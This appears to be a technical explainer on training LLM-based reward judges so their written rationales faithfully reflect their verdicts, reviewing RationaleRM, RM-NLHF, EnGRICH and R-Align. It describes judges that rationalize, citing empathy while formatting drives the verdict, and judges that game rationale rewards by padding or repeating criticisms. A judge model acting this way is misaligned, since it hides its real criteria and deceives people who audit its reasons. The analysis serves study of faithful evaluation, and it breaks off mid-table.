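# Training generative reward models so that their rationales are causally consistent with their verdicts

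## What would it mean for a judge's reasons to cause its verdict?

A generative reward model, or "judge", is a language model that compares candidate answers to a prompt, writes out its reasons, and then states which answer is better. Developers use judges to train and evaluate other language models. The reasons are the judge's *rationale*, and its final preference or score is its *verdict*. Training usually checks the verdict against a human preference but doesn't check the rationale, so a judge can pick the right answer and give reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. Several research groups have tried to fix this by training on the rationale as well. It isn't obvious what would count as a fix, because "the reasons match the verdict" can mean at least four different things.

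### Reward models and the models they train

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main techniques for turning such a model into a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train the language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model, now called the *policy*, generates answers, the reward model rates them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make the highly rated kind more likely. The reward model rates the answers because people could not rate every one the policy generates during training.

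The older kind of reward model outputs only a score. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, as Wu (2025) explains in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field. Training pushes the score of the answer people chose above that of the answer they rejected. The score might track accuracy or length, and the number alone doesn't show which.

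A generative reward model makes the same comparison by writing text. In the template that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model first writes an explanation and then a letter, A or B, in double brackets. *Reward Auditor* uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the letter as the reward. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the verdict. A separate model writes a reference answer to each training prompt in advance, and the judge compares the policy's answer with it. The policy receives +1 if its answer wins and −1 if it doesn't.

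The rationale's content matters in that setup for two reasons, even though the policy never receives it. First, the policy changes during training and starts to produce answers unlike the ones the judge learned from. A judge that favors bullet points may match human verdicts on ordinary answers, then give high scores to a policy that puts everything in bullet points. Second, people read rationales to find out whether a judge has this kind of problem. A rationale that doesn't reflect how the judge reached its verdict won't help them and may well falsely reassure them.

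### How developers train a judge

Each training example is a prompt with two answers and a label for the answer that people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the judge generates judgments, each with a rationale and a verdict, and a rule scores each judgment. The standard rule is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. *S2J* (2025) gives the usual form, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

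*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to turn these scores into updates. GRPO samples a group of judgments on the same pair of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight verdicts match the label, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct judgment gets a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. GRPO then makes the tokens of each judgment more or less likely according to its value. With an outcome reward, every token in a judgment gets the same value, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. A sentence about empathy and a sentence about bullet points therefore get the same credit if each comes before a correct verdict.

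Lai and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains an additional model, the value function, to predict the reward, and it reinforces judgments that receive more reward than predicted. It also limits how much a single update can change the judge. GRPO keeps that limit but replaces the value function with the group's average reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward during training. It uses pairs of judgments on the same input, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge this way, after a warm-up in which the judge imitates good judgments. If the preferred judgment is chosen only by its verdict, two judgments that both reach the right verdict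 never form a pair, so differences between their reasons don't affect training.

### Why an outcome reward leaves the rationale free

Write $q$ for the prompt with its two answers, $r$ for the rationale, $v$ for the verdict, $v^*$ for the human label, and $\pi$ for the probabilities that the judge assigns. The expected outcome reward on $q$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(v=v^*)\big]=\pi(v^*\mid q)=\sum_r \pi(r\mid q)\,\pi(v^*\mid q,r).$$

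The middle term is the probability of the correct verdict, and no rationale appears in it. A judge that is right 80% of the time and cites accuracy has the same expected reward, 0.8, as one that is right 80% of the time and cites layout. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that the reward determines how often the judge reaches the correct verdict, but not which rationales it writes when it does.

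It would be too strong to conclude that an outcome reward has no effect on rationales. The right-hand side of the formula shows where an effect can come from. On average, training favors a particular rationale $r$ to the extent that

$$\pi(v^*\mid q,r)-\pi(v^*\mid q)$$

is positive, i.e. to the extent that the judge is more accurate after writing $r$ than it is on average. Suppose the verdict doesn't depend on the rationale at all. Then the difference is zero for every rationale, and whatever happens to the reasons during training is drift, or a side effect of changes elsewhere in the model. If the verdict does depend on the rationale, the reward favors whatever text tends to come before correct verdicts. That might be a careful comparison of the answers. It might also be a stock phrase that happens to go with the right choice.

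Training usually also includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This penalty helps keep the rationales close to the starting model's habits, whether or not those were good. The habits can still get worse, and Wang and colleagues measured such a decline.

The natural response is a *rationale reward*, a training reward that depends on the rationale's content. To design one, a developer has to decide what makes a rationale good, which requires understanding more clearly how the rationale relates to the verdict.

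### Two routes from the answers to the verdict

A causal diagram of the judgment has three boxes, one each for the answers, the rationale and the verdict. An arrow runs from the answers to the rationale, since the judge reads the answers before it writes. Another may run from the rationale to the verdict, since the judge writes the rationale first. A third runs directly from the answers to the verdict. An ordinary language model generates each token from all the text before it, so when it writes "A" or "B" it can use the answers directly and bypass its rationale.

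*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four causal structures that could connect a model's instruction, reasoning and answer. The paper studies models that answer questions step by step, but the structures also apply to judges. In a causal chain, the answers being judged shape the rationale, and the rationale alone determines the verdict. In a common-cause structure, the answers produce both the rationale and the verdict, and neither affects the other. In full connection, the answers affect the verdict both directly and through the rationale. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning has any effect, and the nearest equivalent for a judge is one that picks whichever answer comes first.

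A common-cause judge is hard to spot by reading because its rationales and verdicts usually agree, as two thermometers in the same room do. But they can disagree. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. So a verdict doesn't have to follow from the rationale written just before it.

We can tell the structures apart by keeping the input fixed, replacing the reasoning, and checking whether the result changes. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that solve math and logic problems, putting random reasoning in place of the model's own. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition, but from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. Evidently, the same model's answers can depend heavily on its written reasoning in one task and very little in another.

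Fu and colleagues also report evidence against the pessimistic view of outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fell from 99.6% to 27.8% accuracy on addition when they replaced its reasoning. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model's answers depend more on its written steps, and they report that the effect grows as training goes on. (The comparison with GPT-4 is loose, since the two models differ in much more than this training, and on multiplication R1 depended on its steps *less* than GPT-4 did.) The result is unsurprising given the formula above, because written steps help a model get sums right, so a reward for right answers also rewards using the steps. It's less clear that preference judgments work this way. If a glance at the formatting predicts the human label about as well as a careful comparison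 does, an outcome reward does little to make the judge's verdict depend on the comparison.

One approach is to block the direct route from the input to the verdict. *CASE* (2026) tries this for step-by-step reasoning, with a mask that prevents the tokens of the final answer from attending to the instruction. The paper acknowledges that this has limits, because the model has already read the instruction while writing its reasoning, and its internal states at those positions still carry information about it. In a judge, bullet points in a response could likewise affect the verdict through the internal states at the tokens of a sentence about empathy. Tests of whether the verdict depends on the reasons therefore need to change what the rationale *says*, because blocking attention alone is not enough.

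### Four properties of a rationale

*Reference agreement* means that the rationale gives the same reasons as a human or a trusted model. Wang and colleagues measure it by splitting human explanations into separate points and counting how many appear in the judge's rationale. They call the result "rationale consistency", though it doesn't measure whether the rationale is consistent with the verdict. Lai and colleagues use a *meta-judge*, a model that grades the judge's rationale instead of the answers, and give it a trusted rationale for comparison. They then compute *spurious correctness*, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale the meta-judge rejects.

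*Textual support* means that the rationale, read as an argument, is accurate about the answers and leads to the stated verdict. Sun and colleagues point out that a rationale can have textual support without reference agreement if it argues soundly from points the reference never mentions, and that it can resemble the reference while relying on false claims about the answers.

*Causal dependence* means that the verdict would change if the content of the rationale changed substantially, for example if it were replaced with an argument for the other answer. Merely rewording the rationale should not change the verdict.

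A rationale is *faithful* if it states what produced the verdict and omits no decisive influence. Unfaithful rationales are usually *rationalizations*, reasons composed to fit a verdict that the judge reached on other grounds. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes such rationales as persuasive to people but citing features that did not cause the decision.

Causal dependence and faithfulness are different properties, though formal definitions don't always make this clear. Tapwal and colleagues define faithfulness as a condition on probabilities: once the texts are given, learning the explanation should not change the probability of any ranking. That seems reasonable for an explanation written after the decision. But a judge that samples its rationale first and then bases its verdict on it violates the condition, because the verdict varies with the rationale even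 when the texts stay the same. A common-cause judge that ignores its own rationale satisfies the condition. Tapwal and colleagues consider the condition impractical to verify, and instead test whether rankings and explanations remain stable when irrelevant labels change.

A reader who has the answers, the rationale and perhaps a reference can check reference agreement and textual support. Reading won't reveal causal dependence or faithfulness, because these concern how the judge reached its verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reward models that grade reasoning cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from after-the-fact rationalization, because they receive only the generated text.

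### One verdict, three rationales

Lai and colleagues illustrate spurious correctness with a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. Answer A sympathizes, then offers a few gentle suggestions in a bulleted list. Answer B explains that the fear response involves the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. Answer A is better because it is kind, and the judge picks A.

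Now add an assumption. If someone removes the bullet points from answer A and runs the same suggestions together as a paragraph, the judge switches to B. So the bullet points decided the matter. Here are three rationales the judge might have written:

1. "Answer A acknowledges how the user feels and reassures them. Answer B lectures them about physiology. A is better."
2. "Answer A sets out its advice as a list, which is easier to scan than B's paragraph. A is better."
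3. "Answer A recommends techniques that psychologists have tested. Answer B contains no advice. A is better."

Suppose also that someone replaces each rationale with an argument for answer B. When the first rationale is replaced, the judge still picks A, because the bullet points had determined the verdict directly rather than through the rationale. When the second or third is replaced, the verdict changes to B.

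| Rationale | Reference agreement | Textual support | Causal dependence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empathy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Bullet points | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| 3. False claims | No | No | Yes | No |

Most readers would want the first rationale, but it is a rationalization. Although every sentence in it is true and the conclusion follows, an auditor could not learn from it that the judge is biased toward lists.

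The second rationale gives poor reasons, but they did produce the verdict. "Barely" is a judgment call because the claim about layout is true and does favor A, but it ignores the difference that matters to the user. Sun and colleagues require a rationale to cover the important differences between the answers, and this one doesn't. It is still the only one of the three that would let someone find the fault and correct it.

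The third example shows that a verdict can depend causally on a bad rationale. The rationale claims that answer A cites psychologists and that answer B contains no advice. Both claims are false, but the verdict depends on them. The rationale is also unfaithful, because it never mentions the bullet points that first inclined the judge toward A.

A meta-judge given the human explanation would accept the first rationale and reject the second, so a reward based on its grades would train the judge to write rationales like the first. The grades would be the same whether the judge learned to weigh empathy, as the developers want, or only learned to write about empathy while the bullet points still determined its verdict.

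The original example has a related gap. Lai and colleagues conclude from the judge's comments about the bulleted list that it relied on the formatting. They may be right, but the judge could have responded to the warmth of answer A and still written about bullet points. To find out, one would have to remove the bullets and see whether the verdict changes.

Causing the verdict is neither enough to make a rationale faithful nor strictly necessary for it. Suppose the bullet points incline the judge to write in favor of A, it writes the same passage about empathy as in the first rationale, and the verdict then follows from that passage. Replacing the passage would change the verdict, so the rationale has reference agreement, textual support and causal dependence. It still isn't faithful, because the judge would have argued for B without the bullets. A judge could also choose A by the direct route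 because of the bullets and report exactly that. Its rationale would then be faithful even though the verdict doesn't depend on it.

Catching the unfaithful version requires varying the answers or what accompanies them, as well as the rationale. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) varies labels, for example by marking one answer as written by a human and the other as written by a language model. It swaps the labels and records how often the verdict changes and how often the rationale mentions the label. If a judge's verdicts change with a label that its rationales never mention, the rationales are leaving out a decisive influence. The paper also expects a perfectly faithful judge to have stable verdicts, but this conflates faithfulness with lack of bias, since a judge that followed the label and said so would be both biased and faithful. Such tests also cover only the cues someone thought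 to vary, so a judge can pass all of them and still base its verdicts on something nobody tested.

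## Can a judge be rewarded for giving the reasons people gave?

People who label preference data often write down why they preferred one answer to the other. An obvious way to reward a judge's rationale is to check whether it gives the same reasons. Wang and colleagues built the most direct version of this in February 2026 and released it as RationaleRM. It rewards reference agreement, and how much else improves as a result is an open question.

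### From comments to a checklist

RationaleRM learns from HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert annotators' preferences between pairs of answers and their comments, covering general conversation, code, science and several languages. Free-form comments are hard to compare with a judge's rationale, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split them into "atomic" reasons that make one point each. They told GPT-5 to keep specific points that could be confirmed in the answers, merge duplicates, and drop vague remarks. GPT-5 also dropped statements on which the annotators contradicted each other and kept only points about problems or errors. The team read 93 of the resulting lists and found them faithful to the original comments.

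In one example, a user wants ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotators listed four points: answer A never names the product, uses hashtags, and runs over the limit, and answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose B, as the annotators did, but o3 gives three of the four reasons and o3-mini gives none. Instead, o3-mini favors B for its emoji and faults A for not *mentioning* the limit, without checking whether A keeps to it.

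A separate language model scores each pairing of a human reason with a judge's reason from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same point with the same evidence and a vague remark gets 0. A matching step then pairs the reasons, using each at most once, so a judge can't get credit for several human reasons with one broad complaint. By this measure, o3's rationale consistency on the ads is 75%. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven human reasons, the best of 19 models reached only about 40%.

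The choice of comparing model seems to matter little. Scores from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). This is some evidence that the matching is reliable, but it shows only that two models agree on when two sentences make the same point.

### How the reward works

In training, the order of the reasons counts too. The judge lists its reasons from most to least important, and the reward is *average precision*, a measure borrowed from search engines. Go down the judge's list, and at each reason that matches a human one, work out what share of the reasons so far have matched. Add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons:

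$$R_{\text{rationale}}=\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot\mathbb{I}(k).$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the $k$-th reason matches and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose people gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The shares are 1 and 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. Now suppose the judge finds the same number of human reasons but puts two irrelevant ones first, so the matches come third and fourth. The shares are then 1/3 and 2/4, and the reward falls to 0.28.

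RationaleRM then multiplies this number by the outcome reward. The total is 0 if the verdict is wrong, however good the reasons are. It is also 0 if the verdict is right but none of the reasons match, so GRPO treats that case the same as a wrong verdict.

A judge can exploit this formula by listing more reasons, because reasons after the last match don't lower the reward and a lucky match raises it. In the first example, a third match at rank ten would raise the reward from 0.56 to 0.66, even if the six reasons before it matched nothing. Wang and colleagues limit every model to the same number of reasons when they measure rationale consistency, but not during training.

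### What changed when reasons counted

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, once on the outcome reward alone and once on the product, changing nothing else. They tested the judges on RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge can detect small differences in content despite differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions of knowledge and reasoning. Both benchmarks score only the verdict. Using the product instead of the outcome reward alone raised the smaller judge's score on RM-Bench from 83.6% to 86.7% and the larger one's from 84.9% to 87.1%. The gains on JudgeBench were bigger, from 70.0% to 79.1% and from 75.7% to 82.0%. The larger judge improved most on JudgeBench's code questions (76.2% to 95.2%) and not at all on its math questions.

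The judges may now be using their reasons, since a judge that has looked for a specific bug has a better basis for its verdict than a general impression. But the product also provides a useful training signal on more of the data, which could explain the result even if they aren't. When all eight judgments that GRPO samples for a pair are correct, they get the same outcome reward and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The product still varies with the reasons they give, so the judge can learn from the pair.

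The two kinds of judge earned almost identical outcome rewards during training, even as their rationales diverged. The outcome-only judge gave worse reasons but picked the right answer about as often, which suggests that better reasons weren't necessary for correct verdicts, at least on familiar data.

The effect on the rationales themselves was large:

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | Both rewards |
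|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

On the creative-writing test, which has 207 comparisons labeled by other annotators, the judge trained on both rewards agrees with people barely more than it did before training. It does better than the outcome-only judge mostly because that judge got worse with training. The judge trained on both rewards seems to have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to comment on, more than a general skill of reasoning as people do.

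The figures for praise come from DeepSeek-R1, which labeled the flaws it found in each reason. Wang and colleagues take the rise to 62% as a sign that the outcome-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, but we can't determine from a reason's wording when the judge made its choice. The fall to 0.05% is also nearly a direct result of the reward, because the human lists consist of specific problems and a reason that only praises one answer matches almost nothing in them. A judge can still pick the winner first and earn the same reward by listing faults in the loser.

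The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to mean right answers with wrong reasons, which could mislead readers who know the phrase from AI safety. There it usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. These experiments don't test for hidden goals, and the o3-mini that praised emoji was judging the ads badly, not scheming.

### When only the reasons count

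The most informative experiment is the one mentioned earlier, in which Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons and its verdicts began to contradict those reasons. It appears in the paper as a short note without figures.

Consider what that reward does. It pays the judge for matching the human list and ignores which answer the judge then picks. If the verdict simply followed from the reasons, this wouldn't matter much. A judge that had learned to list the faults of answer A would go on to prefer B, and accurate verdicts would come free with the human-like reasons. Instead the two came apart. So a judge can have high reference agreement and little causal dependence, and training on the first can leave the second to decay. (Without figures, it's hard to say how often the contradictions occurred, or whether the verdicts had depended on the reasons before this training began.)

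Multiplying by the outcome reward repairs the symptom. It's less clear that it repairs the cause. Write $a(r)$ for the average precision of a rationale $r$, and keep the earlier symbols: $q$ for the prompt and answers, $v^*$ for the human label, $\pi$ for the judge's probabilities. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_r \pi(r\mid q)\,a(r)\,\pi(v^*\mid q,r).$$

If the verdict ignores the rationale, the last factor is the same for every $r$, and the sum splits into two separate parts:

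$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\pi(v^*\mid q)\cdot\mathbb{E}[a(r)].$$

A judge can raise the first part of the reward by predicting the human label and the second by predicting the human comments. If it does both perfectly, it gets the full reward, and its reasons and verdicts agree because both match the annotators'. This is the common-cause structure again, with the verdict coming directly from the input instead of through the reasons. Like the outcome reward, the product favors reasons that lead the judge to better verdicts, but it does not distinguish a judge that uses its reasons from one that writes its reasons and verdict separately.

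Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method requires the rationales to "structurally necessitate" the final label. But the reward doesn't require this, because it compares the reasons with one human record and the verdict with another. To test the claim, someone would have to replace the trained judge's rationale with an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

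### Guessing what people would have said

RationaleRM needs human reasons for every training example, but most preference datasets contain only labels. Another group at Alibaba had already published a method that needs them for only some examples, called RM-NLHF, in January 2026. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their judges on about 164,000 comparisons, of which only about 36,000 came with human comments.

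The group first measured how often judges are right for poor reasons. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationale failed to match the human one in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct. For one specialized 7-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 44%. A judge has only two answers to choose from, so it can easily be right by luck or habit. Correct answers with invalid solutions were very rare on math problems, where a solver is unlikely to guess the right number.

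Where human comments exist, RM-NLHF uses GPT-5-mini to pick out the core arguments on each side, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. It then computes the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's arguments that match human ones (precision) with the share of the human arguments that the judge found (recall). A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. This penalizes unusual reasons less than RationaleRM's product does, because a judge with a correct verdict still gets most of the reward.

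F1 also closes RationaleRM's loophole. Suppose people gave three core arguments and the judge gives three, two of which match. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67 and the judge gets its bonus. If the judge adds three arguments that match nothing, precision drops to 1/3, F1 drops to 0.44, and the judge loses the bonus. Average precision would be 0.67 in both cases if the two matches were at the top of the list.

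When RM-NLHF rewarded recall alone, the judge wrote more and more criticisms and its benchmark scores fell. Rewarding F1 worked for longer, but late in training the judge started repeating the same criticism over and over. Its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse, as also happened in RationaleRM's ablation. RM-NLHF then instructed GPT-5-mini to check for repetition first, which stops that particular exploit.

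For comparisons without human comments, RM-NLHF trains another model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the answers and the judge's rationale. The MetaRM learns from the examples that do have comments, and its prediction supplies the bonus for the others, again only when the verdict is right. Because the judge's writing changes during training, RM-NLHF updates the MetaRM at every step before it scores anything new. A version frozen at the start became steadily less accurate.

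The simpler option of giving a bonus only where there are human comments did worse than giving no bonus. The team attributes this to conflicting signals between the two parts of the data. When half of HelpSteer3 had human comments and the MetaRM filled in for the other half, the judge performed about as well as one trained with human comments on the whole dataset.

The rationale reward improves accuracy less than the paper reports. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the paper gives an average accuracy of 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it, but the first figure averages six benchmarks and the second averages seven. Over the same seven benchmarks, the averages are 63.4% with the reward and 61.6% without it. The correction also weakens the paper's conclusion that the MetaRM works better when it learns only from HelpSteer3 than when it also learns from the label-only data, since the averages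 over seven benchmarks are 63.4% and 63.3%.

The MetaRM also changes what the judge is rewarded for. It has no human reasons to compare with when it scores a rationale, so it can only reward rationales that resemble those that matched human reasons elsewhere. The trained judge's vocabulary shows what these rationales look like. It uses words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than an outcome-only judge, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. The judge has learned to sound as if it finds more real faults, and perhaps it does find more.

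### Writing the checklist first

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *EnGRICH* that both earlier methods reduce a detailed human comment to a single number. Their October 2026 system keeps the checklist and trains on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which have human comments.

A helper called the MetaCritic has two parts. The first reads the prompt and the two answers and writes up to five *keypoints*, specific claims that a good rationale should make about this pair. It learns to do so from checklists that another model derived from human comments. The second part reads the judge's rationale and marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of each, the score is

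$$\text{Keypoint-F1}=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

If a judge matches two of four keypoints, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out the one it got wrong, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. A false statement about a keypoint therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, so the score depends a little on whether the text supports what the judge says. False statements about anything else in the answers don't affect the score.

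As in RM-NLHF, only a correct verdict can receive this bonus. The checklist is also used when all eight sampled verdicts are wrong, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. EnGRICH picks one of the failed judgments, shows the judge which keypoints it missed or got wrong, and asks for a revision without revealing the right answer. If the new verdict is correct, the revision replaces the old judgment in training. This comes closer than anything in RationaleRM to letting reasons change a verdict. Still, a second attempt can succeed by chance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't assume guided revisions succeed more often than unguided fresh attempts.

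They also reran the two earlier methods on their own data. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RationaleRM's reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RationaleRM's large advantage disappears here, but the test is unfair to it. RationaleRM needs human reasons, so it trained on only the 12,000 comparisons that had them, while the others used all 60,000. Coming close to the outcome-only judge with a fifth of the data is arguably a good result. RM-NLHF trained on all 60,000 and still made almost no difference. But these results come from a competitor's reruns, which used different models and a shorter training run than the original.

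The ablations on the Gemma model show more about what the human reasons contribute. The accuracy column again averages the seven benchmarks, and the other two columns compare the judge's reasons with human ones on HelpSteer3.

| Version of EnGRICH | Accuracy | Agreement with human reasons (F1) | Correct verdicts with poorly matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3 | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| No reward for keypoints | 68.2 | 15.0 | 25.8% |
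| No guided revisions | 69.3 | 18.2 | 19.9% |
| Keypoint writer frozen | 66.7 | 16.4 | 23.0% |
| Keypoints used only where human comments exist | 67.4 | 17.4 | 22.1% |

Freezing the keypoint writer after it has learned from human comments lowers accuracy the most, to slightly below the 67.4 scored by plain outcome training. The human checklists apparently don't carry over to other kinds of data. Further training fixes this. On the 48,000 label-only comparisons, it rewards the writer for keypoints that score rationales with correct verdicts above rationales with wrong ones. For most of the data, then, a "human" reason gradually comes to mean a reason that goes with the human choice. This may be a sensible way to find useful criteria, but it moves the target away from what people wrote.

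That table also shows that giving more human-like reasons and choosing the right answer are at best related skills. Without the reward for keypoints, the judge agrees with people less than the version with the frozen writer does, but its verdicts are more accurate.

### Are the annotators' reasons the right target?

All three methods treat the annotators' comments as the correct account of why one answer is better, and there is some evidence for this. The RM-NLHF team labeled 49 rationales by hand as sound or unsound and compared ways of predicting those labels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro measured each rationale's similarity to the human core arguments, the result matched the label in 45 cases. When the same model was asked directly whether the rationale was correct, its answer matched in only 36. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 42 and 24. The sample is tiny, but human comments do seem to help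 a model identify unsound rationales.

Still, a judge can have good reasons that nobody wrote down. HelpSteer3 has a conversation in which the user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator commented that the man's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it drew up the checklist. Later, GPT-5 judged the same pair of answers and made four points. The second, about Douglas Hurd, matched nothing on the checklist, and the other three all matched. In RationaleRM's training, that list would earn (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81, and leaving out the second point, which the annotator had also thought worth making, would raise the reward to 1.

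This also makes a score like 0.37 hard to interpret. Some of the missing 0.63 is poor judgment, and some is legitimate disagreement about what to mention. The natural comparison would be with how well one annotator's list recovers another's. People also disagree about what matters, and RationaleRM hides some of this disagreement by dropping conflicting statements from its checklists and whole examples from its creative-writing test when the annotators disagree. RM-NLHF cautions that HelpSteer3's comments may not suit populations with other regional or cultural preferences.

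A more serious worry is that the annotators' comments may themselves be rationalizations. People can choose for one reason and sincerely give another, and an annotator who has to justify a preference will look for a respectable reason to write down. RationaleRM's check compared 93 checklists with what the annotators wrote, so it couldn't show that the written reasons were their actual reasons.

Suppose that annotators always prefer the answer with bullet points. In 70 of 100 pairs, that answer is also more accurate, and they give accuracy as their reason. In the other 30 it is less accurate, and they cite a small but real fault in the plain answer. A judge that decides by accuracy and reports that as its reason matches the annotators' verdicts in 70 pairs. A second judge always picks the bullet points and lists whatever faults an annotator would mention. It gets full marks on all 100 pairs,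 for both its verdicts and its reasons. RationaleRM, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH would all reward the second judge more.

An outcome reward would also prefer the second judge, because the fault is in the labels. But an outcome reward doesn't penalize the judge for saying that formatting influenced its verdict, while a reward for human reasons trains it to stop saying so. In RationaleRM's results, reasons that were only about style became much more common under outcome training and fell back to about their original level when human reasons counted. This could mean that the judge stopped relying on style or only that it stopped mentioning it.

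The method is partly defensible, because a developer may not care why the annotators chose as they did. If "answer A gets the date wrong" is a good reason to prefer B, then a judge should learn to check dates, even if the person who wrote the comment was really swayed by the layout. The comments then serve as a list of things worth checking, but agreement with them is no evidence that either the judge's or the annotator's stated reasons are faithful. RationaleRM's training prompt encourages this weaker reading of the comments. It asks the judge to predict which answer human experts will favor, so the reasons that follow are naturally a prediction of what those experts would say.

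## Can a second model grade the judge's rationale?

In R-Align, Lai and colleagues use a strong model to write reference rationales, which most preference datasets lack. A meta-judge then compares the judge's rationale with the reference, and the judge earns a reward only if its rationale passes. After this training, the meta-judge accepts judges' rationales much more often. The significance of this increase depends on how well the meta-judge grades and where the reference rationales come from.

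### How R-Align grades a rationale

Every training example has a *reference rationale*, which Lai and colleagues call a golden judgment. The meta-judge reads the conversation, the two answers, the reference and the judge's rationale. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction, and skips polite or generic comments. It then looks for these factors in the judge's rationale, which it grades "Correct" or "Incorrect".

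The meta-judge's prompt instructs it to fail a rationale that reaches the reference's verdict for a different reason, since the judge may have made a lucky guess. For example, the reference might prefer answer B because answer A contains a math error, while the judge prefers B because A has a poor tone. The meta-judge should also fail a rationale that invents faults, or one that just calls an answer "more detailed" when the reference identifies a specific problem.

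R-Align's reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. With a correct verdict, a judge gets the full reward for naming the decisive factors, even if it misses smaller points, and nothing for naming only the smaller points. RationaleRM instead gives partial credit for each matching reason. In one example from Wang and colleagues, two judges prefer the same story, but one matches 8.3% of the human reasons and the other matches all of them.

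Some evidence supports requiring both conditions at once. *RightDiff* (2026), which rewards judges for finding the reference differences between two answers, reports that simply adding the rationale reward to the outcome reward works less well than requiring both. With added rewards, a judge that picks the wrong answer can still earn some reward for plausible commentary.

### Right verdicts with rejected reasons

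To see how Lai and colleagues calculate spurious correctness, take Qwen3-14B before any further training. On 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, its accuracy of 74.1% means about 741 correct verdicts. The meta-judge rejects the rationale in 40.0% of those cases, or about 296, which leaves 445. Lai and colleagues call this remaining share of all comparisons the *fidelity score*:

$$\text{fidelity score}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{spurious correctness})=0.741\times0.600=0.445.$$

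The name suggests faithfulness, but the score only measures how often a judge is both right and in agreement with the reference.

Grading the rationale distinguishes judges that have similar accuracy. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for judging, has an accuracy of 74.7% on the same benchmark, but its spurious correctness is 59.0% and its fidelity score is only 30.6%. Lai and colleagues began examining rationales because a policy trained on RRM-32B's verdicts got worse, while one trained on Qwen3-14B's improved.

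### What the training changed

Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, once with an outcome reward and once with R-Align's. These are the results on HelpSteer3, in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |
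| 8B, before training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
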